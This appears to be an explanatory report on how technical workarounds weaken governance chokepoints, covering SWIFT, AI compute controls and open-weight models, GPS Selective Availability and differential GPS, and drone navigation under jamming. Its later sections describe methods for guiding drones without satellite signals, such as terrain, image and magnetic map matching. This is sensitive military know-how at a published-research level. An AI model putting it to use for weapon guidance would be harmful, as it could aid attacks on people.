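# When technical progress removes the chokepoints that governance relies on

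## How a chokepoint lets a government control a technology

A chokepoint is a service, supplier or facility that most users of a technology must go through and that few parties control. Governments like chokepoints because it is easier to give an order to one telephone company than to ten million callers. They have used satellite signals, telephone carriers, payment networks and chip factories in this way, and now apply the same approach to artificial intelligence. The approach works as long as users have no other way to get what they want, but technical progress often gives them one.

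On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the American AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both for every customer. It could do so because these were hosted models, which stay on servers the provider controls and which customers reach over the internet. Nobody could do the same to an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the files for anyone to download and run. Nobody can recall the copies, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy on such models, lists this among the main risks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, likewise says that a company controls access to a closed model, while people can share and alter open weights without oversight.

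### Levers and substitutes

Whoever controls a chokepoint can use it in four ways. They can deny service, either to everyone or to a chosen group. They can degrade it, as the United States did when it deliberately added error to the civilian GPS signal. They can monitor it, as police do when they tap a line at the telephone exchange. And they can set conditions on it, such as requiring a cloud company to check who its customers are before renting them large numbers of chips. Setting conditions depends on being able to deny service, since customers who can't be refused have little reason to comply. Otherwise, losing one of these abilities doesn't necessarily mean losing the others. For example, a carrier that cannot read an encrypted message can still disconnect the phone that sent it.

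A substitute is a way to get the same result, or a good enough one, without the chokepoint. Whether substitutes remove a chokepoint depends on how easily customers can switch to them, as well as on how many there are. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a paper on foreign investment and dependence, considers only the number, treating a single foreign-controlled channel as a chokepoint and several channels as none. But a second supplier may exist on paper while customers would need years to move to it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) also considers switching costs, the time needed to approve a new supplier, stocks on hand, and the time needed to build new capacity. For example, a company that changes its AI chips may have to rewrite software and retrain engineers even when the new chip looks equivalent.

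A government's control also depends on market share. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, the economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) attribute a dominant country's power to scale and specialisation, which make other suppliers poor replacements. They find that this power grows disproportionately as the country nears control of the whole supply. In a textbook demand model, if a supplier with share *s* of an input stops selling and the remaining suppliers' products are moderately good replacements (an elasticity of substitution of 2), the buyer's effective cost of the input rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). The cost doubles at a share of 50%, rises fivefold at 80% and tenfold at 90%. A supplier can therefore lose much of its leverage while still dominating the market. Cutting its share from 90% to 80% halves the multiple the buyer faces, while cutting it from 50% to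 40% lowers the multiple only from 2 to about 1.7.

### Hubs, and the states that control them

The best-known account of how states use these positions is *Weaponised interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). They argue that real economic networks tend to concentrate, whereas many earlier writers on globalisation had expected networks to spread power out, because nobody could block all of the many routes between any two points. Newcomers join the system that most others already use, which makes it more attractive to the next newcomer. The busiest points become hubs, which are hard to leave unless everybody else leaves too.

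Their main example is SWIFT, the cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system that belonged to a single New York bank. By 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did, which made it a much larger chokepoint than the one the banks had wanted to escape.

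A state with authority over a hub can read what flows through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe all the rest. The state can also limit or penalise other people's use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their term covers denial and conditions, so it is narrower than the word "chokepoint" as defined above.

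A state can use a hub only if it has legal or physical jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions that can give the necessary orders. This explains a difference between financial messaging and the internet. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both monitor other countries and cut them off, so long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States conducted surveillance on a huge scale, using company records and the points where undersea cables come ashore, but it had no institution with the power to make American internet companies cut other countries off. SWIFT, the financial messaging hub, has its headquarters near Brussels, but the European Union lacked a strong financial sanctions regulator and could use the hub only when its member states agreed unanimously.

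Farrell and Newman also describe how such power weakens. Some markets never had a hub, and oil has too many sellers for there to be a single point of control. States keep using a hub only while they are better off staying than leaving, and each use of the hub for coercion makes staying less attractive. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly of the world's communications infrastructure, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. A century later, the United States barred the Chinese firm ZTE from its suppliers, and Beijing began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Clayton and colleagues similarly argue from economic theory that a dominant country can gain by committing itself to restraint, because restraint keeps others in its network.

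Farrell and Newman offered their two case histories, both centred on the United States, as a test of plausibility. The cases show that one government can have an effective means of control over one network and only a partial one over another, for reasons that have nothing to do with technology. They cannot show how often hubs form or how long the power over them lasts.

### Training, inference and the units of computing power

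To train an AI model, a program shows it a vast amount of text or other material and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. These numbers, called weights, fit in a file, and whoever has the file can run the model. Running the trained model on an input, such as a question, to produce an output is called inference.

A single training run for a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, occupies thousands of chips that must exchange data constantly. Running one copy of the finished model takes far fewer, perhaps a few dozen according to Sastry, Heim and colleagues in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Inference, the running of finished models, still uses most of the world's AI computing because so many people use the models at once.

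Engineers count the computing that goes into a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, performs up to 990 trillion operations per second in a number format common in AI work. Because companies own mixtures of chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. The unit is rough because memory and the speed of the connections between chips also limit what a cluster can do.

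An example ties these together. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If chips reach 30% of their top speed in practice, as Sastry and colleagues assumed, then 10,000 H100s would need

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3) ≈ 6.7 million seconds,

or about 78 days.

### Four properties of computing power

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, several universities and policy institutes, argued that computing power is the best means of controlling AI. Data, algorithms and finished models are all information, which people can copy at almost no cost, whereas chips are physical objects with four properties useful for control.

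Large clusters of AI chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and fills a building that needs permits and a large grid connection. A satellite photograph can show a data centre but not what it is computing, and most large data centres do ordinary work. To learn more, a regulator needs reports from the owner.

Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it by unplugging it or refusing a customer's login, and two people cannot use the same capacity at the same moment. Information is harder to control. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

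Computing power can also be quantified. Inspectors can count chips, and every chip has a measurable speed, so a rule can set a numerical threshold. There is no comparable number for a research team's skill.

Finally, production is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

The researchers rated computing power high on all four properties. They rated a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability and only medium on excludability, which is the general form of the contrast between 12 June and a downloaded file. Detectability and quantifiability let a government monitor a technology, excludability lets it deny access, and quantifiability also lets it set conditions based on amounts. A manufacturer could also degrade computing power by limiting the connections between chips, so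 that each chip works normally but no buyer can join thousands of them into a cluster fit for frontier training.

The same paper warns that the control it proposes weakens over time, with computing power becoming "somewhat less governable" each year. Control through computing power works best when a capability takes a great deal of computing, when computing is expensive, and when the work has to happen in a large data centre. Better algorithms reduce the computing a capability needs, and better chips make computing cheaper. Methods for splitting one training run across several sites could reduce the need for a large data centre.

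The computing needed for a fixed capability, such as GPT-4's, keeps falling, while the computing needed for the frontier keeps rising. Much of AI governance now depends on whether these trends continue. If they do, regulators concerned mainly with the newest and strongest models will still have only a few visible companies to oversee. For regulators concerned with a particular dangerous ability, the fall in computing needs matters more, because many developers will eventually be able to build models with that ability.

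*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) bases the case for control on the first three properties and treats concentrated chip manufacturing as a temporary opportunity. Meters built into chips would let inspectors verify how much computing a developer had used. Ansari relies on an estimate that the meters need 18 months to four years of development and then about four more years to spread widely enough. Together, these two stages would take roughly as long as Ansari expects the opportunity to last.

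### Bypassed, weakened or moved

People tend to say that a technology has "escaped" control, which runs together three different outcomes.

Users bypass a chokepoint when they get their result without using it, and its holder can then no longer use it to control them. Germany hoped wireless would make this possible, because Britain could not stop a message at the cable station if it never entered a British cable.

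A weakened chokepoint still blocks some access to a technology, but less than before. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) models this for AI. As training becomes more efficient, an "access effect" lets more people reach any given level of performance. At the same time, a "performance effect" raises the performance that every budget can buy, so the largest spenders tend to stay ahead. Controls on large computing clusters can therefore still restrict access to frontier capabilities while becoming less effective at restricting older ones. The model is conceptual and does not estimate the speed of either effect.

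Control can move from one point to another, and open-weight models may be an example. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that people mostly download these models from a platform like Hugging Face, or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban can reach all of these. Offshore facilities are much harder to reach. The argument is persuasive for ordinary businesses, which will not risk an illegal download. It is weaker for a determined user who already has the file, since one copy runs on little hardware and regulators would struggle to find it.

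Five questions make it possible to compare cases as unlike as a satellite signal and a chip factory:

- Who held the lever? Often a company operates the chokepoint and a government commands the company, and either link can break.
- Which of the four uses failed? Watching may end while denial survives.
- What did the substitute cost, and how well did it work? A poor substitute can be enough for the users a government most wants to stop.
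- How long did the change take? A lever that lasts ten years may buy time for other defences.
- What did control move to, if anything?

Chokepoints that fail tend to attract more notice than those that hold, so a collection of famous failures would suggest that every chokepoint gives way. Farrell and Newman guarded against this by comparing a network that the United States could close with one that it could only watch. This report includes advanced AI chips for the same reason. Governments and companies shut out of that supply have had the money and strong reasons to find a way around the chokepoint, but it still restricts them. One surviving chokepoint can't show how often chokepoints last, but comparing it with the failures can show which conditions differ.

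## Selective Availability: the GPS error that users learned to cancel

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of satellites that the US military built to guide its own forces and then opened to everyone. From 1990 to 2000 the military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, a practice it called Selective Availability. The Air Force ran the satellites, so the government didn't need any company's cooperation, and one setting affected civilian users worldwide. But surveyors, ships' navigators and others learned to cancel most of the error while using the same satellites.

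### How a receiver finds its position

Each of the 24 GPS satellites continuously broadcasts its position and the time it sent the signal. A receiver subtracts that time from the arrival time and multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. A signal from 21,000 km away takes about 0.07 seconds to arrive. A timing error of a billionth of a second changes the calculated distance by 30 centimetres, so the satellites need atomic clocks.

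The receiver has only an ordinary clock. If it runs a millionth of a second fast, every distance comes out 300 metres too long. Engineers therefore treat the clock's error as one more unknown:

measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × receiver's clock error)

The true distance depends on the receiver's three coordinates, so there are four unknowns altogether, and measurements from four satellites are enough to find them.

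The satellites transmit a simple code that anyone can use and a more precise one that the military encrypts. *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a joint study for Congress by the National Academy of Public Administration and the National Research Council, reports that the simple code turned out to be more accurate than its designers had expected. The Defense Department worried that an enemy could use it to aim weapons, and decided to make the simple code less accurate.

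### A deliberate error in the clocks and orbits

The military worsened the civilian signal by varying the satellites' clocks (dither) and broadcasting slightly false data about their orbits (epsilon). Shifting a clock by 100 billionths of a second makes the satellite seem 30 metres nearer or farther than it is. The errors also kept changing in a way that prevented users from quickly averaging them out, as the government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points* explain.

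At the normal setting, a civilian receiver's position was within 100 metres of the truth 95% of the time. With Selective Availability off, the figure was 10 to 30 metres, according to the joint study. Military receivers held secret keys that let them remove the deliberate errors, and the Defense Department specified an accuracy of 21 metres for them, also at 95%. The department could also raise the civilian error well above 100 metres.

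The military had built Selective Availability for wartime. It went into operation on 25 March 1990, but the military turned it off that September, ahead of the Gulf War, because there were too few keyed receivers. Many American soldiers carried commercial ones, which the error affected as much as it would an enemy's. The military restored the error on 1 July 1991, and commanders turned it off again during the operation in Haiti in 1994 and 1995.

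### How differential GPS cancels the error

Differential GPS uses a second receiver at a precisely surveyed point. This reference station uses its own coordinates and each satellite's broadcast position to calculate how far away the satellite should be. The difference between that distance and the one it measures is the error in the signal. The station broadcasts a correction for each satellite by radio, and nearby receivers add it to their own measurements.

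Suppose that a boat is 10 km from a reference station and that both have perfect clocks. The invented distances below are in metres.

| Satellite | Station's known distance | Station's measured distance | Correction | Boat's measured distance | Boat's corrected distance | Boat's true distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21,000,000 | 21,000,062 | −62 | 21,003,063 | 21,003,001 | 21,003,000 |
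| B | 21,450,000 | 21,449,955 | +45 | 21,445,957 | 21,446,002 | 21,446,000 |
| C | 22,900,000 | 22,900,028 | −28 | 22,906,027 | 22,905,999 | 22,906,000 |
| D | 23,600,000 | 23,599,921 | +79 | 23,594,922 | 23,595,001 | 23,595,000 |

Correction reduces the errors in the boat's measurements from between 27 and 78 metres to one or two metres, which is the noise in the boat's own receiver. The station doesn't need the military's keys, and it doesn't need to know how much of the error is deliberate. A fault in the station's clock would do little harm, because it would shift all four corrections equally and the boat's receiver would treat the shift as part of its own clock error.

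The technique works because a satellite sends the same signal to everyone. The military could not give an enemy one error and a fishing boat another, so anyone who already knew their own position could measure the error and share it.

Some error remains, and it grows with distance from the station. A false orbit affects the station and the boat differently because they receive the satellite's signal from slightly different angles, whereas a false clock reading affects all users equally. If the broadcast orbit is off by 100 metres sideways and the boat is 100 km from the station, the error in the correction is roughly 100 m × (100 km ÷ 20,000 km), or half a metre. The upper atmosphere also delays signals by different amounts in different places. Wide-area systems reduce these problems by using many stations to work out the orbit errors separately.

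Corrections also go out of date. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the longer technical volume behind the joint study, describes stations that broadcast both the size of the error and its rate of change, so that a receiver can project the error forward. The projection becomes inaccurate when the rate itself changes. If the dithering accelerated the error by 4 millimetres per second squared, an illustrative figure, the projection would be 20 centimetres out after 10 seconds (½ × 0.004 × 10²). Without dithering, only the natural drift of the atomic clock matters, and the National Research Council calculated that a correction would take about 22 minutes to be out by the same amount. Selective Availability therefore meant that stations had to send corrections far more often, but it didn't stop the corrections from working.

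Differential GPS gave positions accurate to between 1 and 7 metres, so corrected civilian receivers could be more accurate than the 21 metres that the military specified for its own. By 1995 commercial and government services offered accuracy close to 1 metre in the United States and most of the populated parts of the world. Users needed extra equipment to receive the corrections and had to be within range of a station or satellite that broadcast them. Surveyors and shipping companies readily accepted these requirements, but they were a nuisance for hikers and owners of small boats.

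### The 1995 studies

Congress ordered the joint study in its defence legislation for 1994. A panel of the National Academy of Public Administration, led by the former defence secretary James Schlesinger, studied policy and management. A committee of the National Research Council, led by Laurence Adams, a former president of the aerospace company Martin Marietta, studied the technology. Both advised the government to set Selective Availability to zero immediately and deactivate it after three years, keeping the right to bring it back until then.

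The Defense Department knew about differential GPS and still thought Selective Availability was useful. Its representatives told a National Research Council committee that an enemy would be more likely to use the plain civilian signal, which took less effort and skill. Some added that American forces could jam or destroy a local reference station. The committee replied that an enemy able to operate GPS-guided weapons could also operate a differential system. It might buy a commercial service or install its own station, which could take less than an hour. The station could avoid detection by transmitting at low power or in very short bursts. Raising the deliberate error would not help, because the station would measure the larger error too.

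Russia's GLONASS system also had a civilian signal that was free of deliberate error and about as accurate as GPS with Selective Availability off. The committee pointed out that an error of 100 metres would not protect a city from an attacker who only wanted to spread terror. It concluded that relying on Selective Availability would "ultimately fail".

Other parts of the same government were building networks that cancelled the error. The Coast Guard was setting up correction stations for ships. In June 1994, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, announced its Wide Area Augmentation System, which greatly concerned the Defense Department, according to this Clinton Presidential Library history. Under the plan, 24 ground stations would measure errors, and satellites in fixed positions above the equator would broadcast corrections across the country. The Army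 Corps of Engineers, part of the Defense Department, also planned a network. The committee expected the Coast Guard and FAA systems to give civilians better accuracy than GPS would have had without the deliberate error.

The government was thus paying both to create an error and to remove it. The FAA would have needed a correction network anyway for other purposes, such as warning pilots when a satellite was faulty. But the dithering made the system more expensive and complex, and the frequent corrections took up transmission capacity that the FAA could have used for safety messages.

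In a more cautious study for the White House, *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System*, Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995) agreed that corrections from the ground could help users get around Selective Availability, and saw little point in international control of local stations. But they wanted the United States to hold back from offering wide-area accuracy corrections, and to persuade others to do the same, until it had military countermeasures or diplomatic agreements to deal with misuse. Their worry was reasonable, since an enemy could use a national broadcast without building a station. But waiting would have delayed the FAA's network to preserve an advantage that the committee thought was already disappearing.

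The committee had good evidence that potential enemies could use differential GPS, including maps of commercial coverage and a sound account of the engineering, but it conceded that they might not yet be doing so.

### Switching off the error in 2000

President Clinton agreed with the panels that Selective Availability should end, but he did not adopt their timetable. The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996), a presidential directive, committed the government to ending it within a decade, giving the military time to prepare. The directive also required the Defense Department to develop ways to prevent hostile use of GPS without unduly disrupting civilians. Starting in 2000, the president would decide each year whether to continue Selective Availability.

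The first such review ended the practice. On 28 April 2000 Clinton ordered the Defense Department to set the error to zero on all satellites, and announced the decision on 1 May. The change took effect just after midnight in Washington, at about 04:05 GMT on 2 May. Receivers from Alaska to Kenya recorded it within a minute or two, and nobody needed new equipment.

*Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, published by the US National Geodetic Survey, reports positions taken every 30 seconds by a receiver at Erlanger, Kentucky, throughout 1 May, with Selective Availability on, and 3 May, with it off. On 1 May 95% of the positions fell within 45.0 metres, and on 3 May 95% fell within 6.3 metres, about a sevenfold improvement. This was one station on two days, and its receiver used two frequencies to correct for delays in the upper atmosphere, so cheap receivers did less well.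 The government told ordinary users to expect 10 to 20 metres or better. Even with Selective Availability on, the error at a given place and time could be well below the 100-metre standard.

### Why policy moved to regional denial

Selective Availability applied worldwide, as the official *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001) explained to people who had heard that it was still on in their country. The United States therefore could not degrade GPS for one army without degrading it for civilian users everywhere, including airliners and ambulances. By the mid-1990s the academy's panel thought that increasing the error further would endanger public safety and damage the economy, which made the threat of an increase less believable.

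Jamming, which drowns out satellite signals with radio noise, affects only the area around the conflict. It also defeats differential GPS, because a receiver that can't pick up the satellites' signals has nothing to correct. The National Research Council's committee therefore preferred jamming whatever the level of Selective Availability. Under its plan, American forces would need new equipment and training to keep using GPS while they jammed the civilian frequency, because most military receivers then had to find the civilian signal before they could lock on to the encrypted one. The committee also advised keeping the military signal encrypted, so that an enemy would have to depend on the civilian signal, which American forces could jam.

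In the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000), Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defense, said he had asked the military's joint staff in December 1998 for a plan to end Selective Availability, and received its recommendation on 17 February 2000. At about the same time, a final test convinced the Pentagon that it could deny GPS in a chosen region. Money said the decision had been waiting only on that ability, and refused to say how it worked. For example, the United States could deny GPS in the Balkans without affecting people in Berlin or Athens.

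In his 2000 order, Clinton told the Defense Department to do nothing that would prevent it from reactivating the error. Advisers considered removal costly and thought the feature might be useful against an unexpected threat. Some manufacturers therefore still had to plan for an error that no satellite was broadcasting. Aviation Today reported that aviation correction systems would need to keep their complex software for handling the error, and that companies would struggle to test it without a live signal.

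On 17 September 2001, six days after the September 11 attacks, the board that oversaw GPS announced that the government had not used Selective Availability since May 2000 and still did not intend to. In September 2007 President George W. Bush accepted a recommendation to buy the next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the feature. The U.S. Department of Defense acknowledged in *DoD Permanently Discontinues Procurement Of Global Positioning System Selective Availability* (2007) that this would not materially improve the system's performance. The purpose was to remove a source of uncertainty that had worried civilian users.

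### How much the workaround mattered

The National Research Council told the Defense Department in 1995 that Selective Availability was nearly useless against a capable enemy, but the department kept it for another five years, until it had tested a replacement. That timing doesn't quite fit the explanation that the government gave in because differential GPS had defeated the feature. Either the department still saw some value in inconveniencing less capable enemies or it was reluctant to give up one tool before it had another.

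The declassified memos at the Clinton Presidential Library (2026) give several reasons for ending Selective Availability. Defence Secretary William Cohen concluded that it had "minimal military utility", far outweighed by the economic and international benefits of better civilian GPS. National Security Council staff added that enemy systems using GPS for targeting had not appeared as expected. The final memo to Clinton did not mention differential GPS, though an early draft appears to have included a sentence, later deleted, about methods that already gave users very precise positions. Censors withheld most of Cohen's memo, so his reasons for rating the military value so low remain secret.

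After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, President Reagan promised free GPS to civil aircraft, and by 1995 civilian and commercial customers were buying nine out of ten receivers. According to the White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), GPS had more than 4 million users by 2000, in a market worth $8 billion. Many of them had no differential equipment and so had the full 100-metre error, while anyone with a strong reason to avoid it, including a well-organised army, could do so. Car navigation, for example, needed accuracy of 5 to 20 metres, which the plain signal could supply only without the deliberate error.

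Rival systems mattered too, although officials played this down. At the press briefing, the head of the US ocean and atmosphere agency said other countries' plans were not really driving the decision. But the memo Clinton had received three days earlier said that deciding then might influence Europeans who were considering their own system, Galileo, and added, "We hope to discourage Galileo's development." The memo listed this as a possible benefit rather than the main reason, and Europe went on to build Galileo.

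Differential GPS seems to have weakened the security argument for keeping the error, while civilian demand made the error increasingly expensive. The ability to deny GPS by region determined when the error ended. Without differential GPS, the Pentagon would have had a much stronger case for waiting until the 2006 deadline or asking to extend it. If there had been only a few thousand civilian users, there would have been little pressure to stop, even with differential GPS.

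Differential GPS was only a partial substitute because its users still depended on American satellites for every measurement. It corrected the deliberate error in the signal, but American forces could still deny users the signal. To keep navigating without it, users need a source of position other than GPS.

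## Navigation when satellite signals are jammed

Anyone with a suitable transmitter can jam nearby reception of GPS and its Russian, European and Chinese counterparts, together called global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). Armies now do this so often that drone makers have returned to an older way of finding a position, by comparing the ground with a map.

### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming works because satellite signals are very faint when they reach the ground. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a signal from a transmitter 20 km away arrives a million times stronger than one sent with equal power from a satellite 20,000 km away.

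Spoofing means broadcasting false satellite signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong position. Military signals are much harder to forge than civilian ones because they are encrypted, while the civilian format is public. A spoofed receiver may keep showing a position that looks normal, whereas a jammed one usually shows that it has lost its position.

Jamming denies service and spoofing degrades it, but neither lets the operator monitor users or set conditions for them. Both affect everyone within range, often including the operator's own troops, and end when the transmitter moves away or an enemy destroys it.

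Catherine Mignone's *Navigating Without GPS*, a policy paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes the recorded effects of jamming and spoofing. Russian forces have jammed and spoofed GPS across Ukraine since 2022. Ukrainian assessments from 2024 found that this had worsened the performance of two American weapons, the Excalibur artillery shell and the JDAM-ER, a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a GPS-guided glide bomb. In March 2026, Iranian interference around the Strait of Hormuz and the Red Sea disrupted satellite navigation on more than a thousand commercial ships in a single day. In 2019, journalists reported that spoofing in Shanghai had produced false positions arranged in rings.

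Airlines have the same problem near conflict zones. In April 2024 Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, in Estonia, for a month after interference made two of its aircraft turn back. Landings there relied on GPS, and the airport needed time to introduce an approach that didn't.

### Inertial navigation and its drift

An inertial navigation system receives no outside signal, so nobody can jam it. It contains accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, and gyroscopes, which measure rotation. Starting from a known position and speed, a computer adds up the accelerations to get the current speed, and adds up the speeds to get the distance travelled.

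Small errors add up too. If an accelerometer has a constant error, or bias, then

position error = ½ × bias × time²

If an accelerometer has a constant bias of 0.0098 m/s², about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the calculated position is wrong by ½ × 0.0098 × 60², or about 18 metres, after one minute. After ten minutes it is wrong by ½ × 0.0098 × 600², or about 1.8 km, because the error grows with the square of the flight time.

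Gyroscope errors grow even faster. The computer uses the gyroscopes to work out which way is down, and if they drift, it mistakes part of gravity for sideways acceleration. The mistake increases steadily, so the position error grows with the cube of time:

position error = ⅙ × gravity × drift rate × time³

A gyroscope that drifts by one degree an hour causes an error of 1.7 metres after one minute and 1.7 km after ten.

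Better sensors drift less, but they tend to be bigger and more expensive. The Belfer Center paper estimates that quantum inertial sensors, which are expected to drift far less, are five to ten years from regular use on small craft. A cheap drone can instead correct its position from time to time. If it corrected both its position and its speed every minute, the position error from the accelerometer in the example would never exceed about 18 metres.

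### Three kinds of map

The correction has to come from something whose location is already known. Some proposed sources also transmit radio signals, such as mobile phone masts, television transmitters and new commercial satellites in low orbit. These may be harder to disrupt than GPS, but an enemy can jam or destroy the masts, and a company or government controls each signal and could switch it off. Features of the ground can also provide the correction, and they have no operator.

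**Terrain height.** An aircraft can measure its height above the ground with radar or a laser, and subtract this from its altitude above sea level to get the height of the ground below. A single reading of 212 metres might fit thousands of places, but a series of readings along the flight path, such as 212, 230, 251 and 240 metres, fits far fewer. A computer can then find the aircraft's position by matching the series to a stored height map. This works through cloud but poorly over flat ground, where one stretch looks like the next.

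**Images.** A computer can also find a drone's position by comparing pictures from a downward-facing camera with stored satellite images. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method with two stages. A neural network first converts the camera picture and every stored image into lists of numbers, and the computer selects the stored image whose list is most similar. The computer then matches smaller details within that image to find the position more precisely. One field or roof can look much like another, so the paper's system favours a match when the surrounding areas match as well. Image matching needs only a camera, a computer and public satellite pictures. It fails when cloud hides the ground, and changes in light or season can make a place look different from its stored image.

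An aircraft can find its position by measuring the Earth's magnetic field, which varies slightly with the rocks in the crust, and comparing the measurements with a magnetic map. This works at night, in cloud and over the sea. InternetUA's *США випробували навігацію без GPS над Тихим океаном за допомогою магнітного поля* (2026) describes a test by the aerospace company Honeywell and the US Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. An Embraer 170 airliner flew between the Seattle area and southern Alaska, spending 4 hours and 23 minutes over the ocean without using satellites. Magnetic navigation was 89% more accurate than conventional backup methods, but the result is hard to judge because the report gives no error in metres. If a conventional system had drifted by 10 km, an 89% improvement would still leave an error of 1.1 km, which is acceptable over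 an ocean but far too large for finding a building.

The main obstacle to magnetic navigation is that, according to the Belfer Center paper, no public magnetic map covers the whole world in fine detail.

Because these methods fail under different conditions, Mignone proposes using them together. A drone would try image matching first, then terrain, then magnetism, and rely on inertial navigation when all three failed. She built a browser-based simulation of this. Its typical errors of about 6 metres for images, 28 for terrain and 95 for magnetism are design targets, and she says they don't validate any real equipment.

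In one simulated 25 km flight under complete cloud, the drone determined its position at 41 of 44 checkpoints, 31 times from terrain and 10 times from magnetism. The simulation assumes that each attempt succeeds about 78% of the time with terrain and 88% with magnetism. Together these rates would give a position about 97% of the time (1 − 0.22 × 0.12), so the result mostly follows from the assumptions. The route crossed Pratas Atoll in the South China Sea, which is low-lying and mostly water, so a real terrain-matching system would have had little terrain to match.

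### From cruise missiles to small drones

Engineers solved the basic problem of navigating without satellite signals decades ago. The United States fielded a terrain-matching system for cruise missiles in 1983, and in 1986 it equipped its Tomahawk missiles with a system that compared camera images with stored scenes. Modern image matching works on the same principle.

Since then the equipment and the maps have become much cheaper. In the 1980s, only a state could afford the missiles and prepare the maps for them. Today a small computer can do the matching, and Google, Microsoft and public mapping agencies publish much of the reference data. The principle had been public for about 40 years before it began to matter for cheap drones.

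### A competition in Bavaria

The best published evidence on small drones comes from a competition run by SPRIN-D, Germany's federal agency for disruptive innovation, at the Erding airbase in Bavaria. Each team had to fly a drone weighing less than 25 kg around a 9 km course without satellite navigation. The drone had to stay within 25 metres of the ground, avoid obstacles and find small red flags. Teams received a paper map of the flags' approximate positions 30 minutes before the flight and were not allowed to survey the area from the air beforehand.

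Nine European teams took part, and a team from the Czech Technical University in Prague won. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek et al., 2025) explains how they did it.

Their drone estimated its own movement from a camera and inertial sensors, but the estimate drifted. A laser scanner built a height map of the drone's immediate surroundings, up to 60 metres across. The team had already made a height map of the whole area from Bavaria's public survey data. The onboard computer looked for the part of the large map where the edges of buildings and trees best lined up with those on the small one. It compared edges because the drone had no reliable measurement of its absolute altitude and couldn't always see the ground.

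Several places on the map might fit almost equally well, so the computer used a particle filter, which tracks many possible positions at once. As the drone moved, the computer shifted each possible position by the distance it estimated the drone had travelled. It then dropped the positions that fitted the map badly and copied those that fitted well. The wrong ones tended to disappear, and the computer took the centre of the largest remaining group as the drone's position.

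The team reported eight flights. The errors in the table are root-mean-square errors, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large mistakes.

| Flight | Surroundings | Length (m) | Error without map correction (m) | Error with map correction (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Forest and open field | 830 | 8 | 5 |
| 61 | Forest and open field | 495 | 36 | 13 |
| 205 | Urban | 939 | 31 | 10 |
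| 206 | Urban | 1,023 | 27 | 6 |
| 208 | Urban and open field | 872 | 14 | 11 |
| 232 | Forest | 1,256 | 53 | 7 |
| 239 | Forest | 1,371 | 8 | 9 |
| 242 | Urban and open field | 939 | 9 | 11 |

The map correction reduced the simple average of the errors from 23 metres to 9. Without the map, the error ranged from 8 to 53 metres, depending on how much the drone drifted. With the map, it stayed between 5 and 13 metres. The correction slightly increased the error on two flights, but both had drifted very little.

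Those differences of one or two metres are also too small to mean much. The team could check flights 60 and 61, which took place before the competition, against satellite positions. For the other six, it had to reconstruct the true path by hand from recognisable objects, whose positions it knew to within about 5 metres. The paper also lists the same length and duration for flights 205 and 242, which may be a copying mistake.

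To test recovery on Flight 61, the team deliberately gave the drone a starting position that was 32 metres wrong. The computer corrected this once trees came into view, and the error was about 4 metres at the end.

The system struggled in open fields, which had few tall objects to match, so it relied there mostly on its estimate of its own movement, which drifted. The compass was at times wrong by as much as 30 degrees. No team completed the 9 km course. The winner's longest flight was under 1.4 km, and low batteries or faulty equipment ended most of its competition flights. Only two other teams flew autonomously for more than 100 metres, and neither reached more than two flags. Some teams had tried matching camera images to satellite photographs, but this was very unreliable so close to the ground, where a camera sees buildings and trees from a different angle than a satellite does.

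Still, the winning drone did all its calculations on a small computer with an ordinary processor and no graphics chip. It navigated well enough to detect 11 of the 13 flags on its six listed competition flights.

### Finding a position from building outlines

The Czech drone started from a known position. In *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments*, Terlizzi and Fathian (2026) tackled the harder problem of locating a drone that might be anywhere in a large area. They recorded seven flights with a small consumer drone, about 100 metres above the Denver suburbs and business districts.

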